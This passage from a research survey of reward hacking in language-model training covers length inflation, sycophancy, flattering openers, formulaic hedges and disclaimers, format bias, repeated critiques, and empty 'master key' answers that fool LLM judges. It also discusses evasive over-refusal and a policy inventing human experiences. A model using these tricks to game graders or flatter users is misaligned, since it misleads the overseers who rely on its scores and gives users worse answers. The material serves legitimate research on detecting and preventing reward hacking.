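If two wrong answers of 200 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.5, dividing by length gives each token −0.0025 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the long answer only a fifth as strongly per token. For correct answers, the same division favours short ones, so training should lead to short correct answers and long wrong ones.

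Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each version. In both cases, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under ordinary GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on the test problems.

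They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, including TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used. The division may have contributed to the 2023 results, but it can't be the main cause. In the same experiments, the harmlessness reward did not lengthen answers, and when Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack comparisons so that longer answers didn't win more often, the policy's answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148.

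*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also points to the reward as the cause of long chat answers. On a set of general requests, policies trained with a verifier wrote about 440 tokens, fewer than the base model's 668. Policies trained with a reward model wrote 400 tokens when trained on math prompts and 729 when trained on chat prompts.

Dividing by answer length also doesn't fully explain why wrong answers get long. MiniMax-M1's training weighted all tokens equally instead, and wrong answers still grew much faster than right ones. Perhaps the policy keeps generating attempts when it hasn't found a solution. Under equal weighting, the long wrong answers also produced such large updates that the later parts of outputs became garbled, and the team partly went back to weighting by answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank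 the outputs to almost nothing, because the policy could earn the reward without reasoning.

Wrong answers have the lowest rewards in their groups, so someone who reads only high-reward samples will never see the rambling failures. Plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately takes a few minutes. If only the wrong answers are growing, the loss is a more likely cause than the reward. If high-scoring answers are consistently longer than low-scoring answers to the same prompt, the reward is the first thing to check.

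### Telling padding from useful work

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) gives judges a seven-point scale for "necessity" that human readers can also use. An answer gets the top mark if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. It loses marks for repeating points in other words, for boilerplate and pleasantries, and for sections, examples or caveats added only to sound thorough. A reader can apply the scale by crossing out a paragraph and asking whether anyone would miss it. This test would cut everything after the first sentence of the answer about falling out of bed, but it would keep the first two or three sentences of the answer about magnets.

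The test needs some knowledge of the subject, because a caveat about drug interactions that looks like boilerplate to a layman may be the most important line to a doctor. Comparing high- and low-scoring answers of similar length also helps, as Singhal and colleagues did by grouping answers into length buckets. If the better answer usually scores higher at equal length, the reward model has learned something besides length.

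Reasoning needs to be read separately from the final answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, says that most of the growth in length in its run was in reasoning that was not given to the reward model, and concludes that this was not reward hacking. That is reasonable as far as the score goes, because such reasoning can raise the reward only by improving the answer, but some of it may still be wasted. Checking a calculation is useful if it can catch a mistake, but the fourth check of the same sum probably can't. To catch the most extreme cases, MiniMax-M1's developers automatically stopped any output in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was stuck in a loop.

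Some teams can't tell whether their models' answers grew longer through useful elaboration or exploitation of the reward. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), answers to professional questions grew towards a 5,000-token cap until between 35% and 96% of them were cut off. The paper acknowledges that its measurements do not distinguish between these explanations, but reading fifty of the answers might have done so.

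### What the remedies let through

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for length. In 2023 this often stopped the reward from rising at all, which suggests that the reward models rewarded little besides length. It works better with recent reward models, but the policy can still learn to exploit another flaw in the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, four times each. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170 and scores on a multiple-choice test held steady. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. A plausible reason for the overconfidence is that expressions of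 doubt take up tokens, so a policy penalized for length drops them.

A length penalty can also remove useful content. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions and rewarded them for staying close to the length of a reference answer, about 97 tokens. Without that term, Qwen3-8B wrote 149 tokens and its score rose from 49 to 67. The paper treats the difference as verbosity hacking, but the extra 50 tokens could include a step that a shorter answer would leave out, and we can't tell which from the score.

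More recent designs compare lengths within a group of answers to the same prompt. Nemotron 3 Nano's training gives a bonus to the shorter answers in the group, but only if they are high-quality, and sets the bonus's strength separately for the reasoning and the final answer. Verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also adjusts rewards within the group, and reports that the benchmark score rose from 77 to 93 while the average length, at 1,178 tokens, stayed almost exactly the same as the starting model's. These are good results, but a steady length and a higher benchmark score don't rule out the kind of overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found.

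*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) suggests that the strength of the penalty needs attention throughout a run. Tightening and loosening it in cycles gave better accuracy than tightening alone, while answers stayed fairly short.

A hard cap on length is simpler. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* puts no limit on the policy's reasoning but penalises any plan over a strict length limit. This controls the plan's length but not its content. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training against a rubric raised coverage of the rubric by 5.5 points under one judge, while scores on physicians' criteria fell by 28.1. A 4,096-token limit cut the average answer from 11,700 characters to 6,800 but moved the scores by less than three points, so length was a symptom of the problem there rather than its cause.

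A length cap can also prevent the reward from accounting for padding. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. The rewriting model learned to append clauses naming other things the user might have meant, which raised the score because the relevance model gave higher scores to overlapping keywords. The relevance model received only the text up to the cap, so anything beyond it didn't lower the score. The team added one penalty for length within the cap and another for reaching it.

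Other teams correct the reward model itself. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how much of a score is due to length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models. Across all prompts pooled together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers on general requests, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one, whichever direction that had been. Training uses differences between answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation was the wrong one to check.

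Evaluations have the same weakness as rewards, and the usual correction is a length-controlled win rate. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes how this works for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and the corrected win rate is its prediction with the length effect removed. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The corrected rate can still be gamed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's rate between 23% and 29% just by asking it for shorter or longer answers. Correcting for length also can't reveal that a policy has become overconfident instead. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none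 that measured confidence in the trained policy's own answers.

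## Which hedges, disclaimers and flattering openers did reward models favour?

Length penalties can make a policy sound more confident than it should. Other rewards have instead filled answers with unnecessary doubts, warnings and reassurance, and some have produced compliments. These phrases are easier to spot than other padding because they recur almost word for word.

An early example comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the outcome. It listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns, and only at the end mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers noticed this hedging while using the model and suspect that their own instructions caused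 it. They had told labellers to reward epistemic humility (honesty about the limits of one's knowledge), so labellers may have preferred hedged answers and passed that preference on to the reward model.

In another printed answer, the model hedged its explanations but did not question the false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it attributed several theories to experts and noted that they lacked hard evidence.

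### "You are valid, valued, and cared for"

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes a policy whose reward came partly from another language model. People compared answers for helpfulness, and the language model compared them for harmlessness, using one of 16 written principles each time. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) then learned from both sets of comparisons.

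Policies trained too long against this preference model either became too harsh with people who asked harmful questions or added boilerplate to most of their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In one printed example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model clearly rejects the idea, then adds "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offers to listen.

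Such lines would be kind to someone in distress, but the policy wrote them in response to most of the hostile test prompts. The paper doesn't establish why the reward favoured them. One likely reason is that once every answer to a hostile prompt rejects the harmful idea, warmth is one of the few remaining differences between the answers.

Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers, pooling labels over all 16 principles, and making the labels less extreme. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers, so the team limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between two answers, and a 60% label to a gap of only 0.4, so the policy gains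 much less by adding another reassuring sentence. The researchers judged from reading the answers that these changes helped, but they report no count of the boilerplate before and after.

The paper also explains why Anthropic's earlier models, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, often responded to sensitive topics with a canned "I can't answer that". The company had asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal is about as harmless as an answer can be, so this probably produced a lot of data favouring evasion. For the new evaluations, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The harmlessness scores of a policy trained on the old labels then fell late in training, and the researchers suspect that it was becoming steadily more evasive. Workers following the old instructions would probably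 have rated it as improving.

### Agreement with the user

A reward can also favour telling users that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human labels encourage sycophancy, defined as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the labeller's choice for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

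Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although the labellers also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can magnify a small effect, as it does with length. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 points. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of that feature by e^2.4, or about 11. A habit found in one answer in ten would then appear in more than half.

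Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2, an Anthropic chat model, but not all. During training, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to whether users liked a text, and it more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. Yet when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer such mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed.

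Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the correction had no explanation and the agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The model usually scored the correction higher when it explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

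*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Labellers' preference for flattery therefore depends on the topic, the dataset and whether the user is right, but it can still cause problems in a product, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 (covered in a later section).

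A flattering opener is much easier to notice in high-scoring answers than agreement with the user, which the reader can only spot by checking each answer for accuracy and against the user's beliefs. Anthropic gives "what a great question!" as an example of sycophantic flattery, and one of the best-documented searches of high-reward rollouts found this kind of phrase.

### Praise for the question and for the answer

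In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on open-ended tasks such as creative writing and emotionally sensitive conversation. The reward came from a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. In the first runs, which covered only a few skills, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers read saved rollouts with anomalously high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks into types. They don't say how high a reward had to be to count as anomalous or how many rollouts they read, so another team couldn't repeat the search exactly.

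Huang and colleagues report that the policy praised the user's question at the start of an answer ("This is a great question") and also praised its own answer ("The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response"). They don't say which criteria these phrases satisfied. Under the rubric they print for creative and empathetic tasks, the judge assesses emotional connection, insight and composition. A compliment is an easy way to signal connection, and calling the answer well structured may sway the judge's assessment of composition.

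The researchers then wrote a defence rubric, a prompt that has a language model check each answer for the two patterns. The model first isolates the opening sentence and flags it if it refers to the user's question and also praises or affirms it. "This is a great question" meets both conditions. "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field. The model then searches the whole text for self-praise in any of three forms:

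- a phrase such as "this response is" followed by a favourable word;
- a remark that begins with "Note:" or an asterisk and praises the answer's completeness, structure or sources;
- a bold label followed by a similar claim, such as one about the answer's objective tone.

The model quotes whatever it flags, so a person can check its decisions. A flagged answer gets a reward of zero, however good the rest of it is. Huang and colleagues left this check out of the first runs and used it in every later stage. They report that it prevented the sudden reward spikes that had made further training useless, so they could train for longer. They give no figures for this and don't compare it with an otherwise identical run without the check. The finished model scored an average of 5.2 points higher than the original across seven benchmarks, but that gain reflects the whole training recipe, not just the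 check.

Giving a zero to any answer that opens with a compliment is a strong penalty while the habit is uncommon. Suppose training uses GRPO with 16 answers per prompt, and each would score 0.8 without the penalty. If one opens with a compliment, the mean falls to 0.75, so that answer's advantage is −0.75 and each of the others gets +0.05. But if all 16 do, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is a good reason to look for such phrases in short early runs, as Huang and colleagues did.

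The check also has gaps. The model is given only the answer, so it can't identify cases where praise is appropriate. If a job applicant asks whether a question is good to ask an interviewer, "That's a great question to ask" may be the right reply, but it would score zero. The check would also miss a compliment in the second sentence of any answer.

The check covers only the tricks that the researchers had noticed, and one of their own examples shows that a reward for style can also lead a model to invent human experiences. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it doesn't experience emotions as humans do and offered to help the user explore the question. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with "a symphony of ache" and a mountain that was "not a place of danger, but of dialogue". Under the printed style rubric, sentences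 should be short and plain, and any hint of artificiality is a significant failure. The original model's disclaimer was true, but a judge following this rubric would probably have marked it down as artificial. Huang and colleagues present the trained model's answer as a success of style control, and users who want fiction may agree.

Self-praise has turned up in other rubric-based training too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites work by He and colleagues in which models wrote long self-evaluations to fool the judge. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that could give high scores to answers that included claims to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The researchers flagged such claims by matching keywords and phrases, then regraded the flagged answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for every criterion. An answer lost credit if the quotation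 was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. This check is harder to evade than a list of banned phrases because a bare claim to meet a criterion contains nothing suitable to quote.

In one of those runs, at step 600, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so sorting by advantage can't reveal a trick on those prompts.

According to *CARE* (2026), a criterion with a loophole needs rewriting, while a new trick that the existing criteria don't cover calls for a new one. Huang and colleagues added to their criteria once, after their first runs. *CARE* recommends updating rubrics throughout training, as new tricks appear.

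### "Unfortunately, I must disclose"

A stock opener can also appear in correct answers. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations in which the assistant knows a sensitive fact, such as a data breach, and can disclose or conceal it. To find stylistic shortcuts, they gave batches of the trained models' answers to GPT-4o, which scored them from 0 to 1 for odd text, such as repeated tokens, and for templated style. GPT-4o also summarised the patterns it found.

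The smallest Qwen model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the most noticeable habit. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that nearly all its answers opened with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However". The Llama models had milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with "Would you like additional information?" Scores fell as the Llama models got larger, and fell less regularly with size for Qwen.

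The claim that "nearly all" the answers start with "Unfortunately" may be too strong. In GPT-4o's summary they do so "frequently", and neither of the two Qwen3-0.6B answers printed elsewhere in the paper opens that way. Counting the answers that start with the word would show how common it was. The overall score of 0.30 doesn't help much because it averages the scales for style and odd text, so the style score could have been close to 0.6 if odd text was rare.

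Many of the templated answers were truthful. In one, a manager asks about labour compliance at a factory that a hacker has pressured the assistant to protect. The assistant replies that, unfortunately, it must inform the manager that the factory employs children under 14, which breaks labour laws and needs attention. The opener is appropriate because the news is bad and the manager needs to hear it. The reply's last sentence begins with "However" and mentions a maintenance plan for the following week, which is unrelated to the question.

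A grader that checks for lies will correctly pass this answer. Marking "Unfortunately" as an error would penalise an honest disclosure, and the policy might learn to disclose less. The problem is the repetition across answers, which a grader can't see from a single answer. In these conversations the truthful answer often reveals something embarrassing, so "I must disclose" is a good sign that an answer is honest, and a reward model may learn to favour the phrase itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect a shortcut of this kind, one that earns a high reward whatever the content, but they didn't test it by adding the phrase to other answers and scoring them again.

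A stock phrase like this can just as easily accompany a lie. When asked about evidence in a case where a legal document was missing, the smallest Llama model replied "Certainly, and I must confirm" that all the evidence was reliable and preserved. A useful further test would be to give the policy good news to report. If it still began with "Unfortunately", the opener would no longer signal bad news.

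Reinforcement learning may not have created the phrase either. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper prints the reference model's answer to one prompt, which already begins "Unfortunately, no. I must disclose". The trained policy repeats that answer almost word for word and adds a sentence calling for immediate action. The reference model had learned from answers in the dataset, so the phrase probably came from there.

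### How reward models score doubt

Hedges can also lower a reward. The clearest measurement, now rather old, is in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" The replies used 30 common wordings, some plain, some confident and some hedged. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw the start of a reply in each style and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

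| Wording | Average reward | People who relied on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ("The answer is …") | 4.03 | about 90% |
| Confident ("I'm certain it's …") | 0.82 | nearly 90% |
| Hedged ("I think it's …") | −1.86 | about 10% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 points means the plain reply would beat the hedged one more than 99% of the time. The labellers whose choices trained this reward model had a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the answers they rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers. The reward model seems to have turned a slight dislike of hedging into a large penalty, at least on very short factual replies. Newer reward models may behave differently.

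The policies changed as expected from these scores. The base models in the comparison hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the models trained on human feedback did the reverse. People treat a plain statement as a confident one, so when training removes "I think", most users stop checking the answer.

Whether a reward model favours caution depends on whether its training comparisons were judged for harmlessness or helpfulness. Labellers judging harmlessness tend to favour refusals and warnings, while those judging helpfulness may find the same warnings a nuisance. In *Constitutional AI*, researchers had a model revise its answers to hostile prompts up to four times to make them less harmful, then scored every version with preference models trained on different comparisons. With each revision, the harmlessness score rose and the helpfulness score fell. A preference model trained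 on both kinds of comparison also gave the revisions higher scores. The revisions removed harmful content as well as changing the tone, so the scores don't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

Rubrics can reward a disclaimer more directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses medical rubrics that put 8.4% of their total weight on safety items requiring certain content, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before acting. A policy can satisfy such an item by adding the same sentence to every answer. The sentence earns as much credit for a bruised finger as for chest pain, and the policy loses no reward for unnecessary warnings unless another criterion penalises them.

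### When a hedge is right

A hedge is useful when it helps the reader judge how likely the answer is to be wrong. By this standard, some of the hedges that reward models penalise are worth keeping. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, language models answered multiple-choice questions on which random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they hedged. The confident answers were wrong far too often, but a reader would still have caught more errors per check by checking the hedged answers than the confident ones.

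The same comparison works on a policy in training if somebody can mark the answers as right or wrong. If hedged answers are wrong no more often than the others, the hedges carry no information about which answers to doubt. If the share of hedged answers also grows during training, the reward is probably responsible.

A word list gives a rough count of hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", and a separate list of certainty words such as "clearly" and "definitely". It ignores a match if a negation such as "not" is among the three words before it. In the pumpkin answer, the hedge list would catch only "might" and "likely". It would miss the main hedge, "no way to accurately predict", and a reader needs some knowledge of pumpkins to see that this hedge is unnecessary.

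Whether a disclaimer or refusal is a hack depends on what a good answer to the same request would include. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its judge a reference answer and has it label a response as a hack if the response refuses where the reference answers normally, or is overly safe and less helpful. The instructions stress that not all refusals are hacks. Because the verdict depends on the reference, a careless reference answer would make sensible caution look like a hack.

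Specific warnings are easier to judge. A patient can act on "Don't take this with blood thinners," which would be out of place in most other answers. "Consult a healthcare provider" fits almost any medical answer, so a reader has to check whether this patient needs to see one.

Some verbal tics can escape a search for reward hacks. Baldo and colleagues ask a language model to look only for flaws that appear in a group's higher-scored answers but not in its lower-scored ones, and that clearly make the answer worse for its reader. They exclude neutral matters of style because they would rather miss a hack than penalise real quality. "Unfortunately, I must disclose" would probably escape this search, because it does little harm in any one answer and, once nearly every answer opens with it, the low-scoring ones do too.

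## Which formats, templates and empty phrases raised the score?

Formatting is another matter of style that does little harm in any one answer. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and bold type can draw attention to an important warning. It becomes a problem when the policy uses it regardless of context, such as by putting headings and bullet points in a letter of condolence. Adding a list is much easier than improving the advice in it, so a policy will quickly exploit any reward for lists.

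### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the standard early reference, reported that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models of the time tended to favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. It also found that a reward model could pick up a strong format bias when less than 1% of its training data was biased, and that best-of-n sampling and further training then exploited this bias.

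Such a small share is enough because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between two answers. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and in 99,300 of them neither answer contains an emoji. Those comparisons carry no information about emojis. If careless labeling makes the answer with the emoji win 95% of the other 700, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the best-fitting reward for an emoji is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9 points.

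Public leaderboards had the same problem, because people who vote on answers also see the formatting. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, described a correction called style control in a blog post, *Does style matter?* It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ · x),

where s is a model's strength and x lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates the style weights γ together with the strengths, and the corrected leaderboard ranks models by s alone. Length had by far the largest weight. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

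If better models also tend to organise their answers better, the regression used in this correction may attribute some of their quality to style. The correction also covers only the features on its list, so a policy could still gain votes with emojis or a chatty tone.

Rubrics can reward presentation explicitly. In the medical rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined, style and communication criteria had 11.3% of the total weight. The paper suggests that a policy could satisfy these with verbose, heavily formatted answers, but its own figures give this little support. During training, the share of style criteria that the policy met rose only from 54% to 60%, while the share of safety-disclaimer criteria it met rose from 26% to 60%. The style category also includes requests for plain language, so the figures don't isolate formatting, but most of the gain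 in reward clearly came from elsewhere.

### Critiques that multiplied and then repeated

Other policies learned to repeat themselves, including one that was itself a reward model in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained language models to read two answers, write a critique of them and pick the better one. The usual reward for this task checks only the pick, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. When existing models picked correctly, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter model.

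The team therefore added a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. They first measured the resemblance by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. Recall doesn't penalise extra points, and the model learned to write too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one:

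F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The critique earned the process reward if F1 was above 0.5 and the pick was correct. This stopped the flood, but with longer training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its outputs became far too long, and the process reward rose while the reward for correct picks fell. The paper gives no figures for either exploit and doesn't explain why repetition raised the process reward. The language model computing F1 may have counted every repeat as another match. The invented example below shows how much difference that would make when the human critic made three points.

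| Critique | Points written | Human points covered | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focused | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flood | 20 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Unfocused | 8 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Unfocused, with both matching points repeated five more times | 18 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last critique adds nothing to the third, yet it would earn the process reward. The team fixed this by telling the scoring model to check first whether the critique repeated the same arguments.

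Recall had looked like a good choice beforehand. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as right or wrong, and the most accurate automatic measure was recall computed by Gemini 2.5 Pro over all the human critic's points. It matched 46 of the 49 labels, while F1 computed the same way matched 42. But none of those critiques came from a model trained to maximise recall. *Writing-Zero*'s reward model likewise did better on existing answers than in training.

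Models rewarded only for their pick wrote templated critiques that relied on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". On the same validation set, they used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while models trained with the process reward used 4,436. Wang and colleagues take the larger vocabulary as a sign of more specific feedback, which seems fair. But the word that most distinguished the process-reward critiques was "unusable", and someone would have to read the criticised answers to know whether that was accurate.

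### Several replies in one

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found a wider range of exploits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to predict the next line in everyday two-person conversations. Another copy of the model acted as judge, comparing each prediction with the line the person actually wrote. It gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for completeness, meaning how much of the real line's information the prediction kept.

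The score rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a policy that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. Meanwhile, the policies got worse at the task. One check was the log-probability each model assigned to the real next line (higher is better). In another, two people compared 100 predictions from each model with the real lines, without knowing which was which.

| Model | Judge's score | Log-probability of the real line | Win rate against the real line |
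| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | not reported | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained on judge's score, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Trained on judge's score, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Trained to imitate the real lines | not reported | −1.72 | 47.25% |

The win rates show that the policies had stopped sounding human but give no clue to what they were writing instead. For that, the paper lists the exploits the team observed:

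- very long replies;
- needless confirmation of details from the conversation;
- needless clarifying questions;
- alternative replies in brackets;
- word-for-word repetition of recent turns.

Most of these seem to help the policy match a line it isn't shown. A person whose friend has lost a cat might offer sympathy, ask when it happened or suggest getting another. A reply that does all three is more likely to include whatever the real speaker said, and the completeness score, like recall, doesn't penalise the extra content. Bracketed alternatives are the most obvious example. Repeating earlier turns may work because a real reply often mentions the same people and things.

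The team blocked some of the simpler exploits with filters and added a reward term for length, but other exploits then appeared. The paper doesn't specify which exploits replaced which. All of the exploits it lists worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the team had considered too expensive to use as the judge in training. This supports using a stronger judge, although the comparison favours Opus because training had reinforced outputs that exploited the small judge's flaws, not Opus's.

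Gandhi and colleagues had checked the small judge before relying on it. On 100 samples, its scores for meaning and completeness correlated above 0.5 with those from Opus. Opus's scores in turn correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on 50 samples. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. That may be good enough for comparing models on average, but a policy could still raise its score a lot without improving its replies.

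### Answers with nothing in them

Some LLM judges accept responses that have no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, after a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and was meant to reply YES if the response's final answer matched the reference. The average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. When the researchers read the responses, they found only openers such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge consistently accepted.

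The length curve had already shown a problem, and reading one response was enough to identify it. Ranking responses by score would have added little by then, because the judge was consistently passing them.

The researchers then submitted ten such responses, which they call master keys, to a range of judges on questions from five test sets. Three covered mathematics, from primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME). The keys were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the three English openers above, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers a question, so every YES from a judge is a false positive.

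| Judge | False positives, average | False positives, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to check answers) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to check answers) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (the paper's own) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

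The worst case is the highest rate for any one key on any one test set. Claude Sonnet 4's worst case was the blank space on secondary-school mathematics. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94% of the time on a public benchmark for judges, and its verdicts on real answers agreed closely with those of human annotators. Yet on the general-knowledge test set, it accepted "Thought process:" as an answer 67% of the time. If it marks real attempts correctly, a policy that solves fewer than two thirds of such questions scores higher by writing only that phrase than by trying to answer.

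A plausible explanation for the false positives is that a capable judge solves the question itself, finds that its solution matches the reference and outputs YES without evaluating the response. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 54% to zero on AIME, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions. The explanation also fits the results for GPT-4o, o1 and both Qwen models, which had higher false-positive rates on easy arithmetic than on competition problems they would struggle to solve. It doesn't fit those for Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama 3 70B, which showed the reverse pattern.

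Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was an unreliable defense. It lowered the overall rate from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Banning the known phrases wouldn't be enough, because similar ones also work. For example, GPT-4o accepted "mental process" on 16% of GSM8K questions.

Training the judge on examples of empty answers worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as a wrong answer. They added these to 160,000 existing examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set to make Master-RM-7B, which still agreed with human annotators as well as GPT-4o did. But most of the improvement came from the existing examples. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and used only those examples, reduced the average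 rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The new examples mainly removed the worst remaining cases.

A response can give a real answer and also include phrases aimed at the judge. One example in *AdvancedIF* (2025) is the claim that "all instructions are followed." *AdvancedIF* added two criteria to every rubric to address this.

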